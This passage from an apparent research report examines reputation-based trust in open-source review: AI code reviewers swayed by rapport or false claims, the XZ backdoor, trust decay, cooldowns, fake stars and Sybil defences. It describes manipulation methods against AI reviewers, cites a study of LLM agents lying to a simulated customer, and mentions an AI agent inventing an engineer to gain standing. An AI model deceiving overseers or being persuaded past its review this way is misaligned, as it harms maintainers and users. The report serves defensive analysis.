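Friendly conversation can make a model easier to persuade even without a record of useful work. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 the same arguments with and without first trying to build trust, for example through a short exchange of pleasantries or an instruction describing the other party as a long-term collaborator. All the methods made the models significantly easier to persuade overall.

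The models' answers to a trust questionnaire predicted their behaviour poorly, so asking an AI reviewer how much it trusts a contributor would be a weak safeguard. Buyl and colleagues also offered the models imaginary investments with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000. Before any trust-building, Gemini's average investment fell from 58% of the budget at the lowest stakes to 33% at the highest, while DeepSeek's was 75% at both. A gatekeeper needs to be cautious at high stakes to resist a value imbalance attack, and these models varied widely in how cautious they were.

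Higher trust can also make lies harder to detect. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), other agents lied to a simulated customer at about the same rate whatever its initial level of trust, but the customer detected fewer of the lies when its trust started higher. The researchers set the initial level, so the experiment did not test how an attacker might earn trust.

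Researchers have also studied betrayal in repeated games, especially the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1% of decisions with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners kept changing. Most of the models stayed highly cooperative in both cases or cooperated more with changing partners, so they seem to have treated strangers less cautiously than people did.

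Some models also tolerate a good deal of cheating. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes 100-round games run by Fontana and colleagues in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 kept cooperating until their opponent cheated more than 30% of the time. An on-off attacker who makes one harmful change after every twenty good ones would stay far below that rate. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), a model retaliated immediately when its opponent stopped cooperating in round six, then resumed cooperating in round seven after a single concession.

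*The Memory Curse* (2026) found that some models forgave betrayal more readily when they saw little of the history, and that a long history slowed the return of trust. A reviewer that keeps only its last few notes on a contributor might therefore forget an old offence too soon. The notes also need protection from tampering. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), models predicted trust from Bitcoin traders' rating histories, and tampering with recent ratings made the models focus on those ratings and changed their predictions.

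These games are only a loose guide to code review, because players learn of every betrayal at the end of the round. Forgiveness can also be sensible in a game, because it lets cooperation resume after a mistake.

No published study appears to have tested whether an AI code reviewer becomes less careful after a contributor has built up a good record with it. SEVRA-BENCH measures how well reviewers resist false claims in single submissions. It leaves out the author's reputation and harmful changes split across several pull requests.

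A direct test could give a reviewer the same harmful change from a contributor with zero, ten or fifty earlier good contributions, along with any notes the reviewer normally keeps. Including harmless changes would show how often it raises false alarms. A good track record may have a large effect on a reviewer that remembers contributors and none on one that starts each review afresh and can't see the author's history. So far, the evidence for expecting this effect in code review comes from experiments with websites, games and academic papers.

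### Hiding the author or checking the claims

One remedy is to hide information about the author. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested deployed AI reviewers and found that hiding all text written by the change's author restored detection, except where the reviewer also accepted the change when it had a plain description.

Hiding the author's identity could also make review fairer. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) cites an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which people were more likely to reject the same pull request when it was attributed to a woman or an automated bug-fixing program than when it was attributed to a man. Language models can have similar biases. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) collected 192,000 assessments from four models, which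 rated statements on social and political topics. The models largely agreed with one another when they saw no source, but all four gave lower scores when the statements were attributed to Chinese people.

A model can sometimes identify an author even after the name is removed. GPT-4o-mini identified who wrote six of the ten papers that Howell and colleagues used, so the researchers had to alter titles and abstracts as well. Models may likewise recognise well-known contributors whose public code was in their training data. This is less of a problem with an attacker's new account, which has little earlier code for a model to recognise.

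Hiding the author's text also discards a lot of useful context. Without a description of what a change is for, a reviewer may struggle to tell whether a deleted check was obsolete or essential. The description may also link to the bug report that prompted the change, and comments in the code can explain an odd-looking choice. False descriptions are useful too, because a mismatch with the code can expose an attacker. Reviewers in SEVRA-BENCH caught many harmful changes that way. The author's history can be a reason for suspicion as well as trust, for example when someone who has only ever corrected spelling submits a change to the login code.

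A project could keep much of this context by reviewing each change twice. The first review would cover only the code, and the second would add the description and the author's history. If the second review dismissed a problem that the first had found, a person would decide, so a persuasive description could no longer get a warning dismissed without anyone noticing. Two reviews would cost more than one, however, and every disagreement would add to the maintainer's queue.

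Melo and colleagues recommend the other remedy, checking the claims. The reviewer would first list the claims in the pull request, then test each one against the code, the tests, the project's history or independent evidence. For a claim of earlier approval, it would look for the original decision and check who made it and whether it covered this change. It would give no weight to an approval it couldn't find. This would sometimes inconvenience honest contributors, since maintainers do agree to things in private, but a maintainer could confirm the agreement on the pull request.

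Melo and colleagues did not test this remedy, but Xu and colleagues tested a similar one on their coding agents. Before a sensitive action, the agent had to check that the request came from the user or a system rule, that the task required the action, and that the organisation's permissions allowed it. With these checks, none of the harmful requests succeeded with either agent, and both agents completed every task.

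A simpler defence looked up a request's identifiers in a trusted register, but the harmful request still succeeded in 12.5% of tasks with one agent and 17.9% with the other. A genuine identifier doesn't mean that its owner may authorise the action. A code reviewer could make the same mistake by confirming that an earlier approval exists without checking whether it applies to the change in question.

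The perfect result probably overstates how well such checks would work in code review. Xu and colleagues designed every task so that the agent could finish it without taking the harmful action. Real projects sometimes need to remove or rewrite a security check, and a reviewer has to work out when they do.

Checking claims is most useful against false ones, such as an invented approval or endorsement. It helps much less when the attacker has earned trust, because the claims may be true. In 2023, a reviewer that looked up Jia Tan would have found a long list of accepted contributions and real authority to merge changes. Hiding that history from the reviewer would have been safer, because it couldn't then have made the review less strict, but the reviewer would still have had to find the flaw in the code.

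## Can trust decay, limits and waiting periods stop a patient attacker?

Most gatekeepers will keep using some record of past conduct, even if an AI reviewer would be safer without it. Trust decay is meant to improve that record by giving older acts less weight. With the optional forgetting factor in Jøsang and Ismail's beta score, for example, the gatekeeper multiplies the past counts of good and bad acts by a number below one each period, then adds the new acts.

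Suppose the factor is 0.9 a month and a contributor does one good act every month. The good count is 1 after the first month, 1.9 after the second and 2.71 after the third. It levels off near 10, where the tenth lost each month equals the one act added. The score settles at 11/12, or about 0.92.

If the contributor then goes silent for a year, the good count falls to 10 × 0.9¹², or about 2.8, and the score falls to 0.79. If the contributor instead does something harmful for the first time, that month's good count is 9 and the bad count is 1, so the score is 10/12, or 0.83. A year's break therefore lowers an honest volunteer's score more than a first attack lowers an attacker's, and even nine months of silence is enough to do so.

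Decay is useful against accounts that have been dormant. Attackers sometimes take over an abandoned package and publish under its old name, so an owner who returns after three years of silence should be vetted again. Decay does very little against someone who stays active. It also lets more frequent activity earn more trust. Five good acts a month would raise the ceiling from 0.92 to 0.98, and AI tools have made small good acts easy to produce.

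Jia Tan stayed active. The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* records helpful-looking activity by the account in 11 of the 28 months from October 2021 to January 2024. With one good act in each of those 11 months and a decay factor of 0.9, the score just before the attack would have been 0.81. This undercounts Jia Tan's activity, because the timeline lists turning points and leaves out most of the routine work. Its longest gap, from July 2023 to January 2024, came when Jia Tan was the project's main contributor. One good act in every month would have given a score of 0.91, almost the maximum.

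A trust score that drops with inactivity might have counted against Lasse Collin, which would have supported the strangers who were pressing him to hand over XZ Utils in 2022.

### Slow to gain, quick to lose

Wu and Konstantinidis note that reputation usually takes a long time to build and that a single bad event can damage it quickly. A plain forgetting factor, however, discounts good and bad acts at the same rate. With a monthly factor of 0.9, a bad act loses half its weight in about seven months.

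Faster forgetting makes this worse. With a factor of 0.5, the monthly contributor's score settles at 0.75. A bad act cuts it to 0.5, the same as a newcomer's, but three more good months bring it back to 0.72. Faster forgetting discounts old bad conduct as well as old good conduct, so an on-off attacker has a shorter wait before a bad act stops mattering.

Adaptive forgetting is meant to close this gap by remembering bad conduct longer than good. In *A trust evaluation framework in distributed networks*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2006) developed defences of this kind for ad hoc networks, in which devices relay one another's messages without a central operator. In their simulations, the trust system significantly increased the amount of data that got through and detected malicious devices effectively.

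A simple version would keep the factor of 0.9 for good acts and use 0.99 for bad ones. The monthly contributor's score still drops to 0.83 after a bad act, but two years of good conduct then raise it only to 0.86, compared with 0.91 under the plain rule. The drawback is that an honest mistake also lowers the score for years, and the re-review of the University of Minnesota's kernel patches found that about one in seven needed correction.

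Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005), in *TrustGuard*, combine three quantities: R, the contributor's conduct in the current period; H, a weighted average of earlier periods; and the difference between them. Trust is

αR + βH + γ(R − H),

where γ takes a larger value when conduct is getting worse than when it is improving. In one of their experiments α was 0.2, β was 0.8, and γ was 0.2 for a decline and 0.05 for an improvement. A participant with a perfect history who behaves as badly as possible for one period falls from 1 to 0.6. One with the worst possible history who behaves perfectly for one period rises from 0 to only 0.25.

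Srivatsa and colleagues tested the design on a simulated network of 1,024 computers. They measured an attacker's burden as the good conduct it puts in beyond the trust it gets back, minus the misconduct it gets away with, averaged over time. The attackers switched between good and bad conduct every 10 periods. When the system remembered 5, 10 or 15 periods, their burdens were in the ratio 0.63 : 1 : 3.02. Under a simple average without these safeguards, the burden was close to zero.

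The jump between 10 and 15 occurs because the memory becomes longer than the attacker's cycle. An attacker who knows the memory's length can match it, and Srivatsa and colleagues expect a strategic attacker to do so. Keeping every period forever would take too much storage, so they proposed "fading memories", which keep recent periods in detail and merge older ones into progressively longer blocks. Eight stored values can cover 256 periods this way. With a plain memory of 10 periods, an attacker that had misbehaved for 100 periods recovered its standing in 10 more. Fading memories prevent that, although an attacker can still wait out the full 256 periods.

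These results concern attackers who want to keep cheating. They average the attacker's cost over an unlimited future, so one betrayal followed by disappearance barely affects it. Misconduct also lowers the score only once the system registers it. In TrustGuard's design, a server settles disputes over unfair exchanges, and a participant who cheats while that server is offline loses no reputation until it returns. A hidden backdoor gives its author the same advantage until someone finds it. Jia Tan's first harmful release would have counted as another good act for 33 days, and so would the supposed bug fixes that followed it.

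### Limits that ignore the score

A project can avoid some of this by basing the amount of checking on what a change could do. *Reputation Management Systems for Peer-to-Peer Networks* describes a similar idea in PeerTrust, whose score includes a factor that separates mission-critical transactions from minor ones. But a patient attacker can still raise a weighted score. It is safer to set the review requirement by what the change affects, so that a change to the login code needs two reviewers whether its author scores 0.5 or 0.98.

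Permissions can follow the same principle. Someone who has translated a program's messages well for two years could have the right to merge translations and nothing else. Putra and colleagues describe an access-control system in which a trust score is one of the attributes a user needs to reach a resource, so a high score alone isn't enough. Most of Jia Tan's changed lines were documentation and translation, and Jia Tan would have gained much less power from that work if permissions had been confined this way. The problem would have remained, because Jia Tan also wrote code and Collin needed help with releases.

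Jia Tan gained authority over XZ in small steps, so a rule requiring a fresh review at each step would have created several chances to consider together all the powers Jia Tan already held. But only Collin could have done those reviews, and they would have been a weak check because he needed the help and wanted to hand over the work.

Some registries have started to impose limits. According to *package manager trends* (2026), the AUR, a collection of community-maintained packages for Arch Linux, stopped letting people adopt orphaned packages after two takeovers. That would block an attack like the one on event-stream if the owner had already abandoned the package, but not if the owner handed it over privately by email. PyPI, the main Python registry, now rejects new files for releases more than fourteen days old, so nobody can add harmful files to a version that users have trusted for years.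 The npm registry has introduced staged publishing, in which a release waits for approval with a second login factor. This is a good defence against a stolen password, but not against an attacker who is the maintainer and therefore holds the second factor.

The strictest limit is a full review of every sensitive change, whoever wrote it, but this can fail if the list of what counts as sensitive is incomplete. Jia Tan hid the backdoor's code among files for testing how XZ handles compressed data. Long before Jia Tan arrived, the project's notes had explained that many of these files were made by hand and had no source code to read. A reviewer who gave priority to login code, build scripts and cryptography could reasonably have skipped them. An altered build script activated the backdoor, but it appeared only in the published release and not in the public source, so a review limited to pull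 requests would have missed it too.

Reviewers can also read the right file and miss the flaw. On 28 February 2024, Jia Tan added a small typo to a check for Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program may do. The typo made the check fail every time, so XZ treated Landlock as unavailable. The project's history lists Collin as the committer. His name may have been forged, but according to the timeline, he more likely overlooked the typo.

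Unlike decay, these limits reduce what an attacker can gain from one betrayal, and they work without anyone having to guess the contributor's motives. They are easiest to apply in large projects with several active maintainers, but XZ had only two, one of whom was the attacker.

### Waiting before installing a new release

Users can add their own check by refusing to install any release, whatever its author's reputation, until it has been public for a while. William Woodruff named these waits "dependency cooldowns" in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (2025). Attackers usually count on automatic tools to install a harmful version within minutes, before anyone has examined it. Waiting gives researchers and scanners time to find the harmful version and the registry time to remove it.

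Support for waiting periods spread quickly among package managers. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) records that the JavaScript tools pnpm and Yarn added one in September 2025, Bun in October and npm in February 2026. The main Python installers also have one, and Ruby's Bundler followed in June 2026. Rust's Cargo offers one only in experimental builds. Go, PHP's Composer and Dart were still discussing it, and there was no sign of discussion for the Java tools Maven and Gradle.

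Waiting periods are also becoming the default. Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates to a project's components, has held back new releases for three days by default, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Security updates are exempt because delaying a fix would leave users exposed to a known flaw. pnpm has a one-day default, but if no version is old enough, it installs a newer one anyway.

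Defaults matter because few projects had turned the feature on themselves. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot and found 135 early adopters in the ten months to April 2026. Of the 75 adoptions motivated only by security, 43 followed a warning from an automatic checker. Most adopters chose a general wait of seven days and ignored the finer settings. One project mistyped the setting's name, so the wait never took effect.

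Many tools also let users exempt packages or publishers they trust from waiting periods. The code editor VS Code waits two hours before updating extensions automatically, but skips the wait for extensions from Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI. Such exemptions reintroduce reputation into a defence that was attractive mainly because it ignored reputation. Cargo's design avoids a standing list of exemptions by having the user approve one version at a time.

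*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) provides the best measurement of the benefit. It reconstructs 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 that involved 41 malicious releases. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the releases (88%), though pnpm's loose default might have kept out fewer. Woodruff had earlier counted ten attacks, eight of which had less than a week to do damage.

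Every attack that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed used stolen credentials or publishing tokens. Those attackers have good reason to hurry, because the real maintainer may notice an unauthorized release. The samples also include only discovered attacks, and probably over-represent those discovered quickly. The 88% figure is therefore decent evidence about attackers who steal access, but little evidence about a maintainer who turns malicious.

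### Thirty-three days

Jia Tan published XZ 5.6.0 on 24 February 2024, and Andres Freund privately reported the backdoor 33 days later, on 28 March. A three-day wait would have ended on 27 February, and a seven-day wait on 2 March. Snyk holds back automatic upgrades for 21 days, the longest fixed wait in a common tool, but even that wait would have ended on 16 March, 12 days before Freund's report.

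The table compares this with other harmful releases, using waits of one, three, seven and 21 days.

| Harmful release | Time until discovery or removal | Waits that would have kept it out |
|---|---|---|
| chalk and debug, 2025 (stolen credentials) | About 2 hours | All four |
| postmark-mcp 1.0.16, 2025 | About 8 days | 21 days only |
| XZ Utils 5.6.1, 2024 | 19 days | 21 days only |
| XZ Utils 5.6.0, 2024 | 33 days | None |
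| flatmap-stream, used in the event-stream attack, 2018 | 52 days | None |

The tools that offer these waits mostly serve programming languages, while XZ reached people through Linux distributions, so the comparison is hypothetical for XZ. Debian, however, had its own wait. A person has to prepare each new package, which enters the "unstable" version first and normally moves to "testing" after two to ten days if nothing goes wrong. XZ 5.6.0 still reached testing on 5 March with the backdoor intact. Debian's stable version was not affected because it takes new software only through a separate, much slower release process.

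A wait of several months would have protected users from the XZ backdoor, and anyone using Debian's stable version effectively had one. Few software teams would accept that delay for every component, and a backdoor that does nothing visible can outlast even a longer wait. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* acknowledges that the company's three-day default does little against dormant backdoors or sabotage by a maintainer. GitHub chose three days after reviewing 21 incidents, to outlast most attacks without delaying updates unnecessarily.

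One advantage of a waiting period over reputation is that a clean history doesn't shorten it. Most waiting periods are based on the age of each version, so the wait restarts when the attacker adds malware. *ConfuGuard* (2025) examined 240 malicious npm packages whose names resembled those of other packages. In 32 of them, the attacker added the malware at least five days after the first release, possibly to gain users first. A rule based on the age of the package would have missed some of these.

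### Who looks first

The main objection to waiting periods is that they work only if other people install new releases right away. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait are using everyone else as unpaid testers and learning from the hacks those testers suffer. If everybody waited a week, harmful releases might be discovered a week later.

A commenter in a forum discussion, *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, replied that security companies are the first to examine new releases, because finding an attack is good publicity, and that they can do it without installing anything on a working system. The reply is convincing for crude attacks, since scanners can examine a package as soon as it is public, and a security company's automated monitoring did catch postmark-mcp.

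The objection to waiting periods is stronger when the attacker is patient, because developers discovered the XZ and event-stream attacks by noticing side effects while using the software, not through a scanner. If everyone had waited a month to adopt XZ 5.6.0, fewer people would have had the chance to notice anything odd, and the backdoor might have survived longer than 33 days.

The free-rider essay proposes instead that the registry hold back each release for everyone. During the wait, scanners could run, volunteers could test the release, anyone could read a public list of changes, and the registry could notify all the maintainers. This would protect people who never configure a wait, and the first people to examine a release would be those who had agreed to do so.

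Notification would be especially useful against a stolen account, since the real owner would learn of a release they hadn't made. In the XZ attack, the notice would have gone to Jia Tan and to Collin, who already knew that Jia Tan published the releases. A list of changes in the packaged files might have helped more, because it would have included the altered build script. But XZ's releases routinely included generated files that weren't in the public source, so the script would not have looked suspicious unless someone compared its contents with the usual copy.

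## Can vouching and Sybil defences keep out manufactured reputation?

Limits and waiting periods work the same way whether a contributor's good record is real or fake. But a gatekeeper that relies on reputation can be misled, because parts of that record are for sale. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) lists shops that were selling stars in July 2024 for as little as ten cents each, often with delivery within hours. At that price, $100 makes a new project look as though a thousand people like it.

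### Six million suspected fake stars

Hao He and colleagues built a detector called StarScout and ran it on public records of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024, which include 326 million stars. StarScout looks for two patterns. One is an account that stars a single project, does at most one other thing there the same day, and never stars anything else. The other is a coordinated group of at least 50 accounts and ten projects, in which each project gets 25 or more stars from those accounts within 30 days. Facebook has used the same algorithm to find fake Likes.

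StarScout flagged six million stars as suspected fakes, up from about 4.5 million in an earlier version of the study. Some belonged to popular projects that had probably not bought any, since fake accounts seem to star well-known projects to look normal. The study's final count therefore includes only projects where suspected fakes made up most of the stars in at least one month and over a tenth of the total, which left 18,617 projects and 3.81 million stars. In July 2024, the peak month, about one in six of the projects that gained 50 or more stars had a suspected fake-star campaign.

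Nobody outside GitHub can check whether a particular star is fake, so the evidence for StarScout's accuracy is indirect. It found 81% of the projects in a known malware campaign that used suspicious stars. By January 2025, 90% of the projects it had identified were gone from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. The removals are good evidence that the projects were bad, but GitHub also removes malware and pirated software whose stars are real.

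About 84% of the buyers' projects were active for less than ten days, and many had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, probably to disguise malware. One owner carried out a small reputation-building attack using manufactured trust. The project had 197 suspected fake stars and looked like ordinary machine-learning code for six months before the owner added a link to malware.

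Fake stars seem to have brought projects little lasting attention. A 1% increase in a project's fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the following month, about a fifth of the effect of real ones, and after two months the association turned negative. He and colleagues also found no evidence that anyone had used fake stars to win a maintainer's trust. But StarScout works best against sellers, who have to deliver quickly to many customers. A patient attacker promoting only one project need not produce either of the patterns it detects.

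Some signals of reputation take almost no effort to produce. In June 2024, the Open Source Security Foundation warned maintainers about accounts that were commenting on long-closed issues and approving pull requests that had already been resolved. *Reputation Farming Using Closed Github Issues / PRs* (Pursell, 2024) explains that this can make an outsider appear to have contributed to a well-known project. The notice advises maintainers to lock old discussions and report the accounts. It confirms that people were farming reputation this way but lists its use in attacks as unknown. An automatic gate that counts merged pull requests would ignore this activity, but a person or AI reviewer glancing at the account's profile might not.

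### Why one party can pose as many

Bought stars and empty approvals would matter less if a gatekeeper could tell how many people were behind them. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that this is practically impossible in a large open network without a central authority. Someone who knows others only through messages sees their identities but not the people or machines behind them. The only ways to find out whether two identities are separate are to ask a trusted authority, test them directly, or rely on other identities already accepted.

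A direct test of whether two names belong to different parties has to demand something one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard computing puzzles at once. But a party with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten participants. The tests must also run at the same time, or one machine can pass them under any number of names, one after another.

Open source projects use a test of this kind when they ask newcomers for a useful contribution. Newcomers can take it at any time, so one person can earn a place under one name this month and under another the next. Each name still requires its own contribution, but AI tools have reduced the effort that takes.

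Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers makes a project more vulnerable. Suppose a project admits anyone whom three members recommend. An attacker who gets three accounts in can use them to recommend as many more as the attacker wants. Even an attacker who can pass only one test at a time can exploit members who don't coordinate. If 100 members test newcomers separately, the attacker can present a different name to each group of three and get 33 names accepted.

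Douceur's proofs concern computers that know nothing about each other in advance. But a maintainer may have met a contributor at a conference or worked with them for years. Social networks contain a lot of such knowledge, and several research groups tried to use it instead of relying on an authority.

### Counting the links to honest people

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) starts from a network in which a link means that two people know each other well, as colleagues or relatives do, and trust each other not to create fake accounts. An attacker can create a million accounts and link them together freely, but a link to an honest person is much harder to get because the attacker has to deceive that person. The fake accounts therefore form a large region with few links to everyone else.

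A walk that starts at an honest user and moves at each step to a randomly chosen friend will seldom cross one of the few links that lead to the fakes. If there are n honest users and g such links, the chance that a walk of l steps crosses one is at most gl/n. With a million honest users, ten links and 2,000 steps, that bound is 10 × 2,000 / 1,000,000, or 2%.

SybilGuard uses these walks to decide whether one user should accept another:

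1. Each user fixes in advance which link a walk will leave by, depending on the link it arrived by. Two walks that travel along the same link in the same direction therefore stay together from then on.
2. The user who is deciding and the stranger who wants to be accepted each send out walks of about 2,000 steps in a network of a million people.
3. If enough of the walks meet, the user accepts the stranger. Honest people's walks nearly always meet, because the honest part of the network is assumed to be well connected.
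4. Walks from fake accounts have to cross one of the few links to honest people. All the walks that cross at the same link then follow the same path and differ only in how many steps they have left. SybilGuard accepts one account for each possible number of steps, so each link lets in at most about 2,000 fakes.

A successor, *SybilLimit* by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, uses many short walks for each user and compares only where they end. This cuts the number of fakes per link to about ten. The totals below multiply these rates by the number of links, for a network of a million honest users.

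| Links between fake accounts and honest users | Fakes admitted by SybilGuard | Fakes admitted by SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2,000 | About 10 |
| 100 | About 200,000 | About 1,000 |
| 500 | About 1 million | About 5,000 |
| 20,000 | No limit | About 200,000 |

Under SybilGuard, an attacker with 500 links to honest users can create enough fakes to match them in number, while under SybilLimit the attacker needs about 100,000 links. Yu and colleagues also proved that no method based on random walks can do much better, because at least some fakes will always get in for each link.

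That guarantee is useful when safety depends on a majority. SybilGuard gives the example of a backup service that stores several copies of a file, where a few bad copies do no harm as long as most are good. The guarantee is less useful to a software project, because a single trusted account can be enough to publish a backdoor. Jia Tan needed a link to only one honest person, Lasse Collin. The defence would have been more relevant to the accounts that pressed Collin to share control, if he had required them to have links to people he knew.

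### What the defences really detect

These guarantees depend on the honest users forming one well-connected group. Viswanath, Post and colleagues found in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (2010) that SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two similar systems all, in effect, rank people by how well connected they are to a trusted starting person. Fake accounts rank at the bottom if they are poorly connected to that person, but so do honest users from other communities.

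To test this, Viswanath and colleagues built an artificial network of 512 honest users. They rearranged its links step by step, keeping the total number constant, until only five links joined two halves of 256 users each. At each stage they attached 256 fake accounts by 40 links to randomly chosen honest users. As the split deepened, the accuracy of all four systems fell to nearly that of random guessing. By the end, the fakes would have had about 20 links to the trusted person's half, four times as many as the honest users in the other half had, so a system that ranks users by their connections would tend to rank the fakes higher.

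The same thing happened in eight real networks, including networks of Facebook friends and of scientists who had written papers together. The more a network divided into separate communities, the worse the defences did, with a correlation of −0.81.

Open source probably divides in a similar way, since the maintainers of a compression library may never have dealt with those of a web framework. A capable newcomer from another field, or from a country with few contributors, would look much like a fake account. Friedman and Resnick found a similar harm in distrusting newcomers, and here it falls most heavily on people with no connections.

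The other assumption, that fakes have few links to honest users, fit poorly with data on actual fake accounts. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) studied about 660,000 fake accounts that Renren, then China's largest social network, had caught and banned. About 80% of them had no link to any other fake.

Most of the remaining fake accounts belonged to one loosely connected group of 63,541. They had 134,941 links among themselves and more than 9.8 million to ordinary users. A limit of ten fakes per link to an ordinary user would not constrain this group, because its members averaged about 155 such links each. Every connected group of fakes had more links to ordinary users than among its own members, so none matched the pattern that the defences look for.

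Even the links between fakes seem to have been accidental. The spammers used software that found popular users and sent them friend requests. Some fakes had become popular themselves, so the software occasionally sent them requests too, and fakes accept nearly every request. When Yang and colleagues checked 1,000 accounts from the large group, they found that links to other fakes had formed at random points in almost every account's life. Someone deliberately building a cluster would probably have made those links early, so that the accounts looked established before approaching strangers.

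The Renren findings show that an online connection is often much weaker than SybilGuard requires, though they don't refute its mathematics. SybilGuard requires links between people who know each other well, but Renren users were accepting strangers, often because the profile had an attractive photo. They accepted only 26% of the fakes' requests, compared with 79% of those from ordinary users, but the fakes sent enough requests to connect with real users anyway. GitHub connections can be weak too, since following an account takes one click and even a merged pull request may mean only that a maintainer briefly checked a typo fix.

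### Limiting what fake accounts can gain

*Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses*, a later paper by Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues, distinguishes between detecting fake identities and tolerating them. A tolerant system tries to make sure that having more fake accounts brings little benefit, without trying to work out which accounts are fake.

*MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) bases a reputation score on this principle. People rate one another's work, and each person's score depends on how often random walks along those ratings, starting from trusted members, reach them. An attacker must do some real work to get a rating from an honest member, but can then use that account to praise any number of fake accounts. MeritRank is meant to keep the fakes' combined reputation below a fixed multiple of what the attacker earned honestly, however many fakes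 there are.

One defence limits manufactured reputation by scoring accounts with random walks that follow praise from one account to the next. Each person's praise is divided into shares of a fixed total, so someone who praises fifty accounts gives each a smaller share. Each walk may also end at any step. If the chance of ending is 40%, the first fake in a chain behind the attacker gets at most 60% of the attacker's score, the second 36%, and the third about 22%. The fakes' combined score can't exceed 1.5 times the attacker's own, however long the chain is.

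A further rule, connectivity decay, lowers the score of anyone whom the walks reach mainly through one other person. If ten accounts all get their standing from the same sponsor, each loses part of its score. This rule fits the AI Security Institute incident, where the agent's invented engineer was linked to the project only through the agent's own account. But an honest newcomer who has worked with only one maintainer gets the same penalty.

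Nasrulin and colleagues tested these rules on three years of activity by 2,057 participants in the forum of MakerDAO, a cryptocurrency organisation. The simulated attackers already ranked among the ten most reputable members and added fake accounts every week. Ending walks early and penalising single sponsors each reduced the attackers' gains, and the two rules worked best together.

Trust decay made the attacks more profitable. When old ratings counted for less, new ones counted for relatively more, and the attackers could create new accounts with new ratings every week. In a system based on mutual ratings, trust decay can therefore help an impatient attacker with many accounts.

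MeritRank measures an attack's profit relative to the honest work behind it, which makes sense for sharing out rewards. If an attacker does $100 worth of work and fake identities collect another $50, the organisation has lost $50. But an attacker can gain publishing rights to a project without collecting more credit than their work earned. Jia Tan's honest work was enough to get those rights.

### Vouch

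In February 2026, Mitchell Hashimoto, a programmer known for the infrastructure tool Terraform and the terminal program Ghostty, released Vouch, which replaces computed scores with a list that people keep by hand. Hashimoto (2026) argues in *Vouch* that although AI tools have removed the effort that once kept out most poor contributions, every project still has people it trusts, and they should say explicitly whom else they trust.

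The list is a plain text file named VOUCHED.td, stored with the project's code, with one account per line. A minus sign before a name means the project has denounced that person, and a reason can follow. By default, people with at least the "triage" role on GitHub, which lets them sort issues and pull requests, can vouch for or denounce someone by leaving a comment. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* says this requires write access, but Hashimoto's instructions require only the triage role. Being vouched for doesn't give someone the right to vouch for others.

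Vouch can automatically close pull requests from people who are not on the list. Each project decides what a vouch allows and how to earn one, and Hashimoto wrote that "I'm not the value police for the world" (quoted in Willison's *Vouch*, 2026). His own projects ask newcomers only to introduce themselves and describe how they would like to contribute, according to the FAQ quoted by It's FOSS. The FAQ adds that a manipulative person who gets vouched for still can't merge anything, because reviewers decide what gets merged.

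This is a reasonable defence against slop. It takes an honest newcomer a few minutes, much less than fifty documentation fixes would, and someone sending automated pull requests to a hundred projects may not bother. It offers little protection against an attacker willing to write a polite introduction, and AI agents can write those too, as Kai Gritun's email to Nolan Lawson showed. Whitewashing is also easy, since someone a project has denounced need only introduce themselves again under a new name.

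Vouch's more ambitious feature lets a project read other projects' lists and accept their decisions, so that someone vouched for in one place is automatically trusted in another. Hashimoto describes such people as "already proven to be trustworthy", which seems inconsistent with a policy that asks only for an introduction. If ten projects accept one another's lists, an attacker can apply to whichever is easiest to join, and the other nine will accept its decision. If the projects also share denouncements, one maintainer's mistake or grudge could shut an honest person out of all ten.

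Sharing also assumes that trust carries over from one purpose to another. In a discussion on LWN (2025), before Vouch existed, a reader objected to this and wrote of trusting one person's opinion on food, another's on music and a third's judgement of character. A game project may vouch for someone because they are friendly and draw good artwork, but a project that maintains encryption software needs to know other things about them.

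Within months, a developer called rosslazer had turned the lists into a central score. *Show HN* describes a program that collects VOUCHED.td files from across GitHub and gives each person a total, counting vouches from projects with many stars more heavily. The plan was to let projects use the score to approve contributors automatically. A commenter objected that anyone could create a batch of projects to vouch for themselves and buy stars to give those vouches more weight. The commenter also expected the score to push people towards large projects, since a small contribution there would earn more than the same work in a small project.

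Both objections seem right. With stars selling for ten cents each, an attacker could buy the weight meant to make a vouch more reliable. The commenter suggested ranking people much as Google's PageRank ranks web pages, and rewarding vouches from a variety of projects. Nasrulin and colleagues point out that ordinary PageRank is also open to Sybil attacks, because an account's owner can raise its standing by creating links to it. Starting the ranking from a few trusted projects, as MeritRank does, would help, but someone would have to choose them.

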